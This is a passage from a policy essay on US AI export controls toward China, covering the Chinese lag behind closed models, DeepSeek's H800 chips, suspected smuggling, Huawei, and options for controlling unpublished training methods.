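Real followers have done better than the example predicts, even though it assumes that the follower learns every new method immediately. Most measurements put the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If efficiency triples every year, that lag means an effective compute gap of only 1.4 to 1.9 times. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, the gap is 2.2 to 3.8 times. The leading American companies outspend the Chinese ones by much more than that, and distillation probably helps explain why the lag is not longer. The table therefore probably overstates the delay for competitors who can also learn from the leader's models.

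### How much gets around the controls

DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence against the current rules than it looks. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 controls and could legally sell to China for about a year. An H800 does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with neighboring chips less than half as fast. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow connections. Their success shows that the first controls allowed too good a chip, and that know-how can make up for slow connections between chips. It doesn't show that DeepSeek could have trained the same model with a tenth as many chips.

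Smuggling is hard to measure because those involved hide it. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that since 2024, American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. They suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies. A Chinese university with close ties to the army also obtained H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, some of Nvidia's own license requests relied on companies that may be fronts for smuggling.

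Moderate smuggling could supply enough chips for a large training run. Ten thousand H100s would do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as the largest Llama 3 model took. But Amodei's argument is about millions of chips, which would be much harder to hide. Large clusters need a lot of power, spare parts and technical support, and someone has to buy the chips from one of a few suppliers.

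Chinese-made chips are a bigger long-term problem for the controls. Companies that can't buy from Nvidia turn to domestic suppliers such as Huawei, whose chips improve with the extra money and experience. A common argument for selling H200s is therefore that Chinese developers who keep using American chips have less reason to help build an alternative. The argument is convincing if Chinese chipmakers are short of customers. If they can already sell everything they make, American sales add to China's compute without taking much away from Huawei. Beijing has also been reluctant to let companies buy H200s. If it wanted to protect domestic chipmakers, that weakens the argument, because a government willing to turn down better chips won't easily become dependent on them.

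Controls on manufacturing equipment address this problem more directly, since they limit how many good chips Chinese factories can make. But they work slowly, because a factory can keep using the machines it already has. Chinese toolmakers will also improve. Chip controls are still needed, because without them Chinese companies could import the chips they can't make. On their own, though, chip controls would hold China back only until its factories caught up, so a government that cares about the next decade as well as the next model has good reason to keep both.

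### Controlling algorithmic insights

None of these rules would stop a competitor from learning Amodei's few lines of code. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule mentions "algorithmic theft" only as something a foreign power could use advanced AI to commit.

The government could extend export law to unpublished methods, as it already does with unpublished know-how for making advanced chips, but it would first have to define what it was controlling. Chips can be defined by their total processing performance (TPP), and the diffusion rule identified important weights by the compute used to train the model. The value of a method is its compute-efficiency gain over the best public alternative. Officials couldn't know that gain without running experiments, and it may differ at another scale. The control list is also public, so any competitor who read an entry for a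 method that limits extreme values inside a model's experts would learn what to try.

Officials could avoid describing individual methods by controlling all unpublished technology for training models above some amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule would cover every important secret, along with an enormous amount of routine code and correspondence. Companies would need licenses for many of the foreign engineers they already employ, because showing them controlled technology counts as an export. Chip designers already comply with similar rules, so an AI company probably could too. But most of the Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, and if the rule drove them away, they would take to China the know-how it was supposed to protect.

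Restricting publication would have much greater drawbacks. It would require changing the exclusion for published information, and American courts might not allow that. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption export rules, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The benefits would also be small because the leading companies already keep their best methods secret. The burden would fall mainly on universities and on open developers such as the Allen Institute. American developers also learn from published work, including DeepSeek's, and published ideas accounted for most of the improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun.

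Sanderson and colleagues want governments to understand and anticipate algorithmic research, and potentially to guide it. Governments could understand it without new export controls. If companies told regulators in confidence how fast their compute needs were falling, officials could judge how long a threshold such as 12 million TPP would remain useful. Guiding the research would be much more ambitious, since officials would have to recognize a dangerous improvement before the researchers had finished testing it.

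A narrow control on deliberate transfers seems easier to justify. Trade-secret law protects a company from theft, but it doesn't stop the company from licensing its training recipe to a Chinese partner or giving it to a laboratory in China. The government could require a license for such transfers, based on where the recipient is headquartered, as in the chip rules. This would not affect published research or conversations between colleagues in the United States. The same approach would work for unpublished weights, which are easier to define than a training recipe. The rule might rarely matter, though, because few companies want to give their best methods to a competitor.

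Export law adds little protection against spies and careless employees. A spy is already breaking the law, and customs officers can't inspect what an engineer remembers. Measures inside the company, such as the compartmentalized information and insider-threat programs that RAND recommends, limit how many people know a secret. They also let the company protect a method without describing it to the government.

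A company may spend too little on security from the country's point of view, because it bears the expense of security and the delay to its research, while part of the harm from a leak falls on others. The government can correct some of this by warning companies about particular spies, helping them vet staff, or making good security a condition of its contracts. The benefits depend on the kind of secret, and security does more for an unpublished optimizer or data filter than for an approach that a public release has shown to work. Better security at OpenAI might not have delayed DeepSeek's R1 by much, because the release of o1 had already revealed that its approach worked.
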